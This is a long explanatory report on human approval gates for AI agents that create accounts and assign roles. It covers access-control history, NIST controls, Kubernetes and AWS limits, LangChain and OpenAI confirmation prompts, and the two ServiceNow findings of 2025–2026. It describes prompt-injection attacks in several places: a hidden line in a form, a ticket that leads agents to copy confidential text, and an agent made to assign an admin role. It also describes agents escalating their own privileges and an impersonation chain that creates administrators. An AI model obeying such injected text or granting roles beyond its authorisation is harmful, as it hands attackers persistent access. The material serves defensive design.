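# Human approval for AI agents that create accounts and assign roles

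## Accounts, roles and approval gates

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, for example searching a database, sending an email or changing a setting. Companies now connect agents to the systems that control access, so the agents can create user accounts, assign roles to them or reset their passwords. These are privileged actions, meaning they change who can do what. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, which holds the change until an authorised person or program accepts it.

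Suppose a finance manager tells the company's AI agent for IT support that a contractor starts on Monday, will stay three months and needs to read supplier invoices. The agent creates an account, which is a record of a person or program that can sign in, together with a credential such as a password. It assigns the account a role, which is a named bundle of permissions, such as "invoice reader". It may also add the account to the finance group, because only members of that group can open the shared folders. The permissions, roles and group memberships that an account holds are its entitlements. Whoever asks for a change is the requester, and whoever accepts or refuses it is the approver.

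Roles vary widely in how much access they grant. In Entra ID, the Microsoft directory where many companies keep their accounts, a Reports Reader can view sign-in and audit reports, a Helpdesk Administrator can reset ordinary users' passwords, and a Global Administrator can manage everything in the directory. Assigning any of these roles takes the same basic steps of picking an account, picking a role and saving.

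### Why accounts and roles are a special case

Stopping an agent does not remove the accounts it has already created. Agents can also do a lot of harm without touching an account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists system resets and the deletion of critical records as actions that call for human review. But an operator can end the deletions by stopping the agent, and can then restore the records from a backup.

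An account that an agent creates for a contractor keeps working after the agent stops running. MITRE's *Create Account*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, classifies the technique under "persistence", meaning ways of keeping access to a system, because an intruder with a new account no longer needs a remote-access tool on the machine. Permissions can even outlast the account that held them. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, an attacker who creates an account under a deleted user's name can inherit all of that user's rights, according to the project's *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. If last year's contractor had the same user name and nobody removed the old permissions, the new account may start with more access than anyone requested.

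A new account also lets someone act without the agent. The limits that the company put on the agent (a short list of tools, a filter on its inputs, a log of its steps) do not apply to the contractor or to anyone who gets hold of the contractor's password. Resetting a credential on an existing account has the same effect. Microsoft points out that holders of the Application Administrator role in Entra can add a credential to an application and then act as that application. If the application is allowed to create users, those administrators can in practice create users too.

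The agent may also be able to lift its own limits. In much business software, a role assignment is a row in a table, with an account in one column and a role in another. Entra also stores applications' permissions as records, which an administrator can, in Microsoft's words, "read, update, or delete like any other data". Suppose the support agent can write to such a table and holds no other role. When it tries to open the payroll, the software denies access because no row pairs the agent with the payroll role. If the agent adds that row, its next attempt succeeds. The same method works for any role, so an agent that can write role assignments in effect holds every role the table can assign, including the one with the most permissions. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's current roles will badly underestimate its access.

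Entra's Privileged Role Administrator role, for example, cannot create or update users, but its holder can assign any Entra role to anyone, including Global Administrator to themselves, and a Global Administrator can create users. Microsoft likewise warns that permissions that allow granting authorisation let an application "grant additional privileges to itself, other applications, or any user". It also warns that permissions a program grants through Microsoft's interface take effect immediately, without review or confirmation.

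An agent can assign roles even with a general tool for creating records, if that tool has access to the role table. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes an example, the ServiceNow flaw of January 2026, in which an outsider posing as an administrator could have a built-in agent create a new administrator.

Some systems block this route. Kubernetes prevents users from granting rights they do not have themselves, unless they hold the "escalate" or "bind" permission, which switches the check off. Under this rule, however, an agent needs every right it assigns. The support agent would have to be able to read invoices before it could give the contractor that right, and an agent that sets up accounts for the whole company would end up with most of the company's entitlements.

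The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that no agent be allowed to modify its own privileges. Read literally, this rule would still let an agent create a second account, give it the large role and keep the password, so the rule must also cover any account whose credentials the agent can set. Microsoft considers any system that can manage or broker access to privileged roles part of the control plane, the layer that governs the rest, and says it needs protection at that level. By that test, the support agent and the software that handles its approvals are among the most sensitive systems their company runs.

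### Whose identity the agent uses

The log entry for the contractor's new directory account must include someone's name, and whose name appears depends on how the company has connected the agent.

The agent can act under its own identity, using an account with its own entitlements. The directory checks those entitlements, and the log records that the support agent created the contractor's account. The manager's name is not recorded unless another system logged the request.

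An AI agent can act by impersonating a manager. The directory then applies the manager's rights and records only the manager's name, so someone reading the log cannot tell the agent's actions from the manager's.

The agent can instead act by delegation, working for the manager while keeping its own identity. The system records both the agent and the manager, typically because the token the agent presents identifies both.

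*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one security token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Impersonation in this sense can be legitimate. The standard provides for it, with optional limits on scope and time, and Kubernetes suggests that administrators use it to avoid accidents, by working from a weak account and borrowing a stronger identity when they need one. However, impersonation loses information, because the request need not show the receiving system that an agent is involved. Delegation keeps that information and can also narrow what the agent may do. Microsoft explains that under delegated access in its own products, a program's privileges depend on both its own permissions and the user's. A manager who cannot create accounts does not gain that ability by going through an agent that can.

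Many teams never settle whose identity an agent acts under. Microsoft's July 2026 advice on agent permissions describes teams that cannot say whether it is the agent's own, a delegated user's or some mix. They find out during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role. It is then also unclear which approvals the action required. For example, a team cannot enforce a rule that managers may not approve their own requests without knowing whose request it was.

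### The confused deputy

Giving the agent its own identity lets the log show accurately which actions it took, but it also introduces a problem that predates language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to its own system directory so that it could store them there. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite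 the billing data.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. It was a confused deputy, meaning that it had more authority than its caller, and the caller led it to use that authority for the caller's own ends. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and the list of names would have kept growing. Tymshare tried a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would then have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not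 have one.

A junior employee who has no authority over accounts might ask the support agent for an administrator account. If the agent acts under its own identity and nothing else intervenes, the directory checks the agent's entitlements, which are sufficient, and creates the account. The employee has then used the agent's authority to do something they had no authority to do, as the customer did with the compiler.

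Someone can misuse an agent without ever speaking to it through prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the screening software will approve it. In the contractor's case, someone might hide a line in a start-of-work form telling the agent to assign a bigger role than the manager mentioned.

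This is harder to fix than the compiler, which a programmer can change to keep a customer's file name separate from its own. A language model predicts what comes next in a single run of text, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the instructions and the data in that text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. On this view, the better protection is a deterministic safeguard outside the model that limits what the whole system can do. An approval gate is such a safeguard if it is built into the software that writes the account record, but not if it is only a line in the agent's instructions telling it to ask first, which other text may override.

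David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the support agent from finishing its job, because after reading the contractor's form it would have only the contractor's privileges, and the contractor has none yet. An approver with the necessary authority therefore has to review the proposed change and grant the missing permission.

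### What a gate has to establish

To do that job the gate must answer three questions: who is asking, what exactly will change, and who may say yes.

An approval request has to name both the agent and the person behind it. If it names only the agent, the approver cannot tell whether the person behind it is a finance manager or a junior employee. If the agent impersonates the manager, the request looks like a routine one from a colleague, and the approver cannot see that a program wrote it after reading a form submitted by a stranger.

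The approver needs to see the account, the role, the groups, the resources they cover and the end date, because a request to "set up the new contractor" could mean three months of read access to invoices or a permanent administrator account. A missing end date matters as much as a wrong role because, as Microsoft observes, temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The approver also needs to know what access the account already has, since several reasonable roles can be dangerous in combination.

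The approver must have authority over the role being assigned. Separation of duties also requires that no person or program both request and approve the same change. Agents make this rule easy to break by accident. Microsoft offers programs a permission to create approvals and respond to them on behalf of a signed-in user. If a gate relies on Microsoft's approval service, an agent with this permission could both file and accept a request when working for a manager who is also an approver. An agent that can write role assignments can also bypass the gate by appointing an approver.

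The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide beforehand which actions go to the gate. In the contractor's case, an agent making that decision might skip the gate, because the hidden line requesting a bigger role could also describe the change as routine.

### Approving an agent and approving an action

Companies also use "approval" to mean clearing an agent for service. A security team reviews the support agent, decides which tools and roles it gets, and signs off. This decision sets the outer limit of what the agent can do, but the team cannot know exactly what the agent will change, because the contractor has not been hired yet.

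The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which the first approval has to substitute for the second. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate, because every action ran under a trusted identity that the organisation had approved.

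The same mistake can occur inside the software, over a shorter time. If a program checks entitlements only at start-up and reuses the result, an attacker can exploit what the agencies call a stale "allow" decision. In their example, a customer support agent relies on cached authorisation for account-management functions when each request should be checked.

An agent's approval can also go out of date when its access expands. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than intended without rethinking the design. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, and a separate approval at the time of each high-impact action, including privilege changes.

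An organisation needs both kinds of approval. Without a limit from the first approval, the person approving each action is the only barrier and has to judge anything the agent might propose. It is less clear how much an agent should be allowed to do even with both in place. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading excludes creating accounts. Yet they also call for prior human approval of high-impact actions, which makes sense only if some agents will take such actions. A cautious company could follow both pieces of advice by letting the support agent draft the contractor's account and having separate software create it only after the approver accepts the draft.

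## Access approval before AI agents, 1975 to 2022

Requiring one party to approve a change that another requests is a much older safeguard than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. Under one of them, separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers. Banks already used it for safe-deposit boxes, and the military used it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

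A lock that needs two keys is safer because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. When a manager requests an account and someone else approves it, an impostor who fools the manager must still fool the approver. But if the approver accepts whatever the manager sends, the manager alone decides who gets an account.

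Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying access by default. If a faulty mechanism wrongly refuses access, people complain and someone repairs it, but a fault that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed. By this reasoning, an approval gate that cannot reach its approver should refuse the change.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney reached a similar rule from bookkeeping in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. In their example, a company buys goods in several steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who could do all of this alone could order from a fictitious supplier and pay for goods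 that never arrived. If a different employee handles each step, which Clark and Wilson called separation of duty, the fraud needs accomplices.

They also applied the rule to access control. In their model, the system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and anyone who can change the list for a program may not run that program. An IT support agent that can write role assignments would break this rule if it gave itself the payroll role and opened the payroll.

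The paper prompted a workshop in October 1987, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The workshop's sponsors included part of the National Bureau of Standards, a US agency. The bureau later became NIST and wrote these principles into its requirements.

### An approval gate from 1975

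Saltzer and Schroeder had also described something close to an approval gate for changes to permissions. They first asked whether an imaginary user, O'Hara, could get access to file X. Checking his current access is not enough, because he might be able to change the file's access list. If he cannot, he might still be able to change who may edit that list, and so on.

In the arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder discussed, a department administrator could change any access list in the department, and a system administrator could overrule them. This resembled the hierarchy of real organisations but lacked their checks on authority. A savings bank manager, for example, could allow a withdrawal without the customer's passbook, but only after advertising its loss in a newspaper. At some companies, a manager could open an employee's locked cabinet only by borrowing the key from a security office,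 which recorded the loan in a logbook.

To get similar checks on a computer, a designer could add a field called a prescript to each access list. When someone tried to change the list, the system would first confirm that they had the authority to do so. It would then read the prescript and take one of these actions:

- make the change at once
- record who made it
- delay it for a day
- hold it until another user attempts the same change
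- hold it until a designated party sends a signal

The last two options are approval gates. A designated party could send the signal without looking closely at the change, but a second user who has to attempt the same change must know which person is to get which permission, so a mistake in the first attempt is more likely to be noticed. The record and the one-day delay are weaker because they help only if somebody is watching. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on records because a clever attacker could alter them.

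They wanted independent judgement to moderate "otherwise unfettered use of authority". They wrote in 1975 that neither existing nor proposed systems had developed the idea very far.

### How the principles became requirements

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. The current edition dates from 2020. A minor release in August 2025 did not revise the three controls most relevant here, according to NIST's list of changes.

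The control on account management, AC-2, requires designated people or roles to approve requests to create accounts. The organisation must also decide which types of account it allows, set conditions for joining groups and roles, monitor account use, and review the accounts at regular intervals.

AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before the system carries it out. NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder, and advises organisations to weigh the risks of requiring dual authorisation where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

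AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify which duties to keep apart and to set people's permissions accordingly. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access do not also administer the audit logs. Otherwise, someone could grant themselves a role and then delete the record of it.

NIST's text for these controls has blanks where the organisation specifies who approves an account, how often reviews take place, which commands need two people and which duties to separate. AC-2 does not itself require the approver to be someone other than the requester. A company that does not list "requesting and approving accounts" among its separated duties could let a manager approve their own request and still comply with the wording of AC-2.

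AC-2 requires approval for creating an account, but for role membership it requires only "prerequisites and criteria" that the organisation chooses. Approval can be one of those prerequisites, and for powerful roles it should be, because adding an administrator role to an existing account can do more damage than creating an ordinary account.

NIST accepts that an organisation may skip its normal authorisation process when it needs an account quickly in an emergency. It requires the organisation to remove or disable such accounts automatically after a set time.

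### An ordinary access request

Before AI agents, a finance manager who needed an account for a contractor typically filled in a form. The details varied between companies, but the process usually had seven steps, most of which correspond to something in NIST's catalogue.

1. **Request.** The manager signs in to a request system and names the contractor, the role and the end date. The system can limit the choices to account types and roles that the company allows.

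2. **Justification.** The manager explains that the contractor will check supplier invoices for three months. The approver uses this to judge whether the role fits the work. Later reviewers need it too, because NIST asks them to determine whether the original reason for a privilege still holds.

3. **Conflict check.** Software compares the requested role with the contractor's existing entitlements and a list of forbidden combinations. Someone who can record invoices, for example, should not also be able to authorise payments. NIST warns that conflicts can span several systems. A check inside the accounting software would not notice that the contractor can already approve payments on the bank's website.

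4. **Choice of approver.** The request system sends the form to someone with authority over the role, often the owner of the data. For administrator access, NIST's examples of approvers include the system's owner, the business owner and a senior security officer. If the finance manager also owns the invoice data, the system has to find somebody else.

5. **Grant.** After the approver accepts, an administrator or a program creates the account and assigns the role. The system records the change.

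6. **Expiry.** The system disables the account on its end date. NIST prefers automatic removal of temporary accounts to removal whenever an administrator finds it convenient. It also wants account managers to hear within a set time when a person leaves or changes jobs, since the contractor might finish early.

7. **Periodic review.** Someone goes through the accounts and privileges and removes those that people no longer need. If a company does this every three months, a mistaken grant made just after one review could last until the next.

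Programs were creating accounts at the fifth step long before AI agents existed. NIST's catalogue covers automated account management, including creating accounts as they are needed, under business rules set in advance, for people or programs the system has no record of. A conventional program of this kind copies the approved role from the form to the directory, whereas an agent might read the contractor's CV and decide which role would be suitable.

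### Temporary role activation

The contractor's account has its role at all hours, although the contractor uses it only during working hours. This matters more for administrators, because anyone who steals an administrator's password at night also gets the administrator's powers. Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service for the Entra directory, reduces this risk by letting people activate a role only when they need it.

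Suppose a company wants its helpdesk supervisor to create accounts occasionally. An administrator makes the supervisor eligible for Entra's User Administrator role, which lets its holder create and manage users. Eligibility alone gives the supervisor none of the role's permissions.

When the supervisor needs to create an account, they open the service, select the role and choose how long to keep it, up to a maximum that the administrator has already set at between one and 24 hours. The role's settings may also require the supervisor to type a reason, give a support ticket number and pass multifactor authentication, which asks for further proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

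If the role requires approval, the service notifies the approvers. Approvers cannot approve their own requests. If nobody responds within 24 hours, the supervisor has to submit a new request. Once an approver accepts, the service activates the role, then removes it when the time runs out. The company can look up past activations and schedule reviews of who should remain eligible.

This lets the company refuse access when deciding whether to make the supervisor eligible and again at each activation. If the company requires multifactor authentication or approval, a stolen password alone is not enough to use the role.

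However, the approver of a temporary activation approves a role for a period of time, rather than a particular change. A supervisor who is given the role for an hour to create one account can create fifty, and those accounts keep working after the hour ends unless someone gives them end dates.

### Limits that need no approver

Some systems automatically refuse certain grants, whoever asks. Kubernetes, for example, stops users from granting rights they lack, as described earlier. It stores permissions in roles and gives roles to people or programs through separate records called bindings. A role can apply to the whole cluster (all the machines that Kubernetes manages together) or only to a namespace, a named section of the cluster.

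Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* illustrates the rule with a user called user-1, who cannot list Secrets (stored items such as passwords and keys) across the cluster. Even if user-1 may create roles and bindings in general, Kubernetes blocks user-1 from creating a cluster-wide role that includes permission to list Secrets. It also blocks user-1 from binding an existing role with that permission to someone across the cluster. Kubernetes makes these checks in the interface that receives the changes, so they apply even if the company uses a different system to decide who may do what.

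Suppose an administrator wants user-1 to manage access to a single namespace. The administrator creates a role called role-grantor, which lets its holder create bindings and use the built-in admin, edit and view roles in them. The administrator then gives user-1 this role in one namespace. User-1 can now give a colleague the edit role there without already having its permissions. They still cannot grant other roles whose permissions they lack, and they gain no new power in other namespaces. If the administrator doesn't list the three built-in roles by name in role-grantor, user-1 can bind any cluster-level role in the namespace, including one that gives full control over everything there.

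Kubernetes checks which role user-1 grants but not who receives it, so user-1 could take the edit role themselves and read the Secrets in that namespace. According to Kubernetes, a person with the edit role can also run software under any service account (an account meant for a program) in the namespace and so gain that account's access. If one of those accounts can list Secrets across the cluster, user-1 could then do so too, without granting the forbidden permission. An administrator deciding whether to delegate role assignment therefore has to consider every service account in the namespace.

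A role can also change after someone has granted it. Kubernetes does not let anyone switch an existing binding to a different role, partly so that an administrator has to check that everyone listed in the binding should receive the new one. But administrators can add permissions to the built-in roles, and people who already hold those roles receive the new permissions too. Approving the built-in "edit" role for a colleague therefore also approves any permissions added to it later.

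The rule also needs an exception at the start, when somebody has to grant permissions that nobody yet holds. Kubernetes provides a superuser group for this purpose but advises against adding users to it, because members bypass every permission check and removing their bindings does not take away their access.

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, an administrator can attach a policy called a permissions boundary to an account. The account's own permissions then take effect only for actions that the boundary also allows. The boundary does not grant any permissions by itself.

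A central administrator can use this to let a team leader create accounts for the team. The administrator writes a boundary that covers file storage and monitoring, and allows the leader to create accounts only with that boundary attached. The administrator must also prevent the leader from editing or removing the boundary, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave in their O'Hara example. If the leader gives a new account full administrator permissions, by mistake or on purpose, the account can still use only file storage and monitoring.

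Either a permissions boundary or the role-grantor arrangement lets an agent set up accounts without holding every right it grants. But neither can determine whether a permitted grant is sensible. The team leader could give storage access to the wrong person, and AWS would allow it. Someone who knows that person's job would have to catch the mistake.

### What the workflows assume about the requester

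Approval workflows work best when the requester is a verified person who makes few requests and is accountable for them. Companies seldom needed to write these conditions down when employees filled in the forms themselves, but each condition is less likely to hold when an AI agent makes the request.

Checking every access, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". In their glossary, they distinguish a principal, the entity to which a system grants permissions, from a user, the individual who is accountable for what happens. The principal and the user match when a finance manager signs in and fills in a form, but not when an agent impersonates the manager. Multifactor authentication can show that the manager was present at sign-in, but not that the manager wrote the request.

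One NIST control covers software that acts on a person's behalf. It addresses the confused deputy problem by preventing chosen software from running with more privileges than its users have. Under that control, the support agent could create accounts only when acting for someone who can already create them.

In practice, the time it took to fill in a form limited the number of requests. None of the three NIST controls limits how many requests an approver may handle. An agent can submit hundreds in the time a manager takes to write one, and approvers who face a constant stream may start accepting requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents may also weaken the monitoring that should catch bad approvals. NIST's examples of suspicious account use include signing in at times or from places that do not fit a person's normal pattern, but these signs are less informative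 for an agent, which may work at any hour from a data centre.

Accountability is harder to replace. Separation of duties makes fraud difficult because two people have to agree to commit it, and each risks losing their job or being prosecuted. Two agents don't face these risks and don't need to agree. If both use the same language model and read the same form, one hidden instruction might lead the first to request an administrator role and the second to approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold the keys, but the protection they described depends on no single deception working on both key holders.

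Saltzer and Schroeder also considered software that its users could not fully trust. A company that borrowed a program from an outside supplier had to let it work with company data, and auditing every such program would have cost too much. They discussed confinement, which lets the program use the data but prevents it from giving anyone else access. An agent that sets up accounts cannot work under that restriction, because its job is to give people access. Where sensitive information had to leave confinement, they wanted a person to judge each release first. They called finding a systematic way to do this "a research topic".

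## Confirmation prompts and the two ServiceNow findings, 2025 to January 2026

The simplest approval gate for an AI agent is a confirmation prompt. Before the agent takes a proposed action, its software asks someone whether to go ahead and waits for the answer. In a chat, that person is usually the one who made the request. Who answers the prompt mattered in two security findings about ServiceNow, a company whose cloud software many large organisations use for IT support. A prompt could have stopped the attack in the first finding, but in the second the agent asked for confirmation twice and the attacker answered both times.

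### How an agent pauses for an answer

To assign a role, a language model writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to use. Ordinary software then runs the tool. For the contractor, the call might name the role-assignment tool, the contractor's account and the "invoice reader" role. Nothing changes until the software runs the tool, so it can hold the call and ask a person first.

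LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a popular toolkit for building agents, describes roughly these steps:

1. The model proposes one or more tool calls.
2. The software compares each call with a policy that the developer wrote. Looking up an account might need no review, while assigning a role does.
3. If a call needs review, the software stops the agent and saves the state of the conversation, including the call.
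4. The company's application shows the call to a reviewer.
5. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the call, and the application sends back the decision with the identifier of the paused conversation.
6. The software reloads the saved state and carries on. An approved call runs exactly as the model proposed it. After a rejection the tool does not run, and the model receives the reviewer's reason, if there is one.

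OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes nearly the same cycle for OpenAI's toolkit. The application can store the agent's state, so a reviewer can answer the next day and the agent will continue from where it stopped.

In LangChain, the review policy can depend on the values in the call, so a developer could let the agent assign "invoice reader" without review and require review for every other role. But LangChain applies the policy again when the agent resumes, and if the call no longer needs review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose a developer requires review only outside office hours. The agent proposes an administrator role at midnight, the reviewer rejects it at nine the next morning, and the software assigns the role anyway because the office is now open. LangChain tells developers to write policies that always give the same result for the same call.

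A reviewer can also approve calls they have not seen. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an ordinary approval as covering one call, but a reviewer can also approve future calls to the same tool in advance. A manager who chooses this option when the agent tries to assign "invoice reader" will not be asked about the next role it assigns with the same tool, even if it is an administrator role.

Neither toolkit specifies who may answer. The software uses the conversation identifier in LangChain's fifth step to find the agent to resume, but the identifier contains no evidence of who made the decision. OpenAI likewise leaves it to the developer's application to approve or reject the call. A developer can send the question to an authorised approver and check that person's identity before passing on the answer, but it is much less work to show the question in the chat where the request came from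 and accept any reply. OpenAI's sample program similarly accepts a yes or no from whoever is at the keyboard, which is adequate for a weather demonstration.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also recommends that developers check the identity behind each sensitive call, show the exact action to a separate reviewer or policy program, and refuse the action if the review times out. Creating an administrator account deserves the same precautions because it can do as much damage as most of the actions this advice covers.

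### Supervised mode in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's AI agents, which it sells as Now Assist, have a similar pause. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* explains that each tool for working with records has an execution mode. A supervised tool needs a person's input while the agent is running, and an autonomous tool does not.

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* describes supervised mode as a way to limit the harm from an agent "not executing as expected". ServiceNow suggests it for agents that can take sensitive or critical actions. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes the setting in the guide *AI Agent tools* as a choice about whether to ask the user for permission. In both descriptions the agent is the possible source of trouble and the user is the safeguard.

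The setting applies to each tool separately, but an administrator can override it everywhere with a ServiceNow system property that makes whole agent workflows autonomous, including their supervised tools. The property is off by default. A company that relies on supervised mode has to check this property as well as each tool's setting.

According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an agent by default runs as the user who started it, with that user's roles. It can instead run under a dedicated account with fixed roles, which lets it complete tasks that the user lacks the rights to do. This is useful when an employee needs a password reset, but it also makes Hardy's confused deputy problem possible.

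Running the agent as the user avoids that problem only if the instructions come from the user. The findings of November 2025 and January 2026 showed two different ways this condition can fail.

### November 2025: instructions in a support ticket

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security products for business cloud software, published tests in which a user with almost no rights exploited an administrator's agents. AppOmni's Aaron Costello had set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and another could read, create and update records.

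Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket whose description told an agent to copy text from a ticket the user was not allowed to open. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket, the agent followed the instructions in the description instead. It used the second agent to help, and the text ended up in the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

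AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the attacker leaves the text in a record and another user's agent reads it later. The attacker never prompted an agent directly and had no permission to use one. ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from reading the confidential ticket, but they let the agents read it because the agents were running with the administrator's rights. David C's rule of thumb is that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Following it would have prevented the copying, because the attacker wrote the description and could not open the confidential ticket.

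In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the admin role to a malicious user. Agents also sent out the contents of records by email where the system could send it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents could recruit each other because of three conditions, all of which held by default:

- The language model that the agents used supported the feature. Both of the models that customers could choose at the time did.
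- The agents belonged to the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents into one team when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- The agents were "discoverable", meaning that other agents on the team could find them. ServiceNow marked them this way when a company published them.

An administrator who deployed a harmless ticket-sorting agent alongside a powerful record-editing agent had therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it. An administrator who checked only the ticket-sorting agent's own tools would not have seen that it could have records edited through the other agent.

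ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it more clearly. The Hacker News reported Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options. In effect, ServiceNow and Costello disagreed about who should be responsible for making the settings safer. ServiceNow left this to customers, although customers were unlikely to look for a connection that the software had made for them.

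AppOmni mainly recommended putting privileged tools in supervised mode, including any tool that can change records or send email. It also advised customers to leave the override property off, divide agents into small teams that each handle one task, and monitor what agents do.

Supervised mode would have given the administrator a good chance of catching the attack in Costello's main test. The administrator had asked the agent to sort one ticket, and the agent would have asked for permission to copy another ticket's text into it. An attentive administrator would probably have found that odd. But a user can still approve a bad action, so AppOmni went too far when it wrote that these attacks succeed only when tools run autonomously.

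An approver is less likely to notice an attacker's change when it resembles the request. If a manager asks the support agent to create a contractor's account, and an attacker's line in the start-of-work form leads the agent to assign a higher role, the manager still sees the prompt they expected, for a new account with a role. They will notice the problem only if they read the prompt and know the roles well enough to see that this one is wrong.

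### January 2026: an email address as proof of identity

The second finding involved someone with no ServiceNow account. AppOmni, which named the flaw BodySnatcher, reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. It became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, also by Costello, starts with Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Employees can use it from other programs, such as Slack, without signing in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow then has to verify that a message comes from a genuine connection to the other program, which it can do by checking a secret credential. It also has to identify the employee who wrote the message, which it can do by linking the person's identity in the other program to their ServiceNow account.

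ServiceNow later added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own agents. A series of four design errors made it possible to create administrators through these connections.

The first error was that the new connections came with the same secret credential for every customer, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer whose connections were active. The credential alone was of little use to an attacker, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider.

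Next, ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof of identity. A sender who had the shared credential could give any user's address, and ServiceNow linked the sender to that user's account without asking for a password or a second factor. Work email addresses are easy to find or guess, so in practice the attacker could choose which user to impersonate.

Even with both errors, Costello considered the risk fairly small as long as the attacker could reach only the chatbot's fixed workflows. The worst the attacker could do was message human support staff in an administrator's name, for example to ask for an account. The staff's replies would go to an address the attacker could not access, so the attacker could not keep up a conversation.

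The third error let the attacker use AI agents as well as the chatbot. ServiceNow allowed the linked user to start agents through the same connection, and an agent then acted as that user, with the user's rights. Limiting the agent to those rights would have been reasonable if the link had been reliable. Costello also found that any active agent could be started this way if the user had permission to run it, even if the company had not made it available in any chat.

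Finally, ServiceNow had supplied one of those agents as an example to every customer who installed the product. The agent had a tool that could create records in almost any table, including those for accounts and role assignments, so it could create an account and make it an administrator. In its November article, AppOmni had described the same agent as limited to tickets and similar tasks, which suggests that even a specialist can easily underestimate what an agent's tools can access.

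In a demonstration, Costello used the chain to create an administrator account, reset its password and sign in. This required no prompt injection because the agent did what its apparent user asked.

ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official catalogue record, shows some of the reasons. An attacker could work over the network, needed no existing privileges and did not have to get a victim to do anything. The record describes the flaw more cautiously than AppOmni does, as one that could let an outsider impersonate a user and do whatever that user may do. The description does not mention new accounts or AI agents, although the record lists Now Assist AI Agents among the affected products. If the impersonated user is an administrator, the permitted actions include everything in AppOmni's demonstration.

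No attacks using the flaw are known. In January, CX Today quoted ServiceNow as saying it was unaware of any exploitation against its customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded the exploitation status as "none" on 14 January. This does not rule out an attack, because conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started the conversation, as Costello told TechInformed. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an email address from outside the company.

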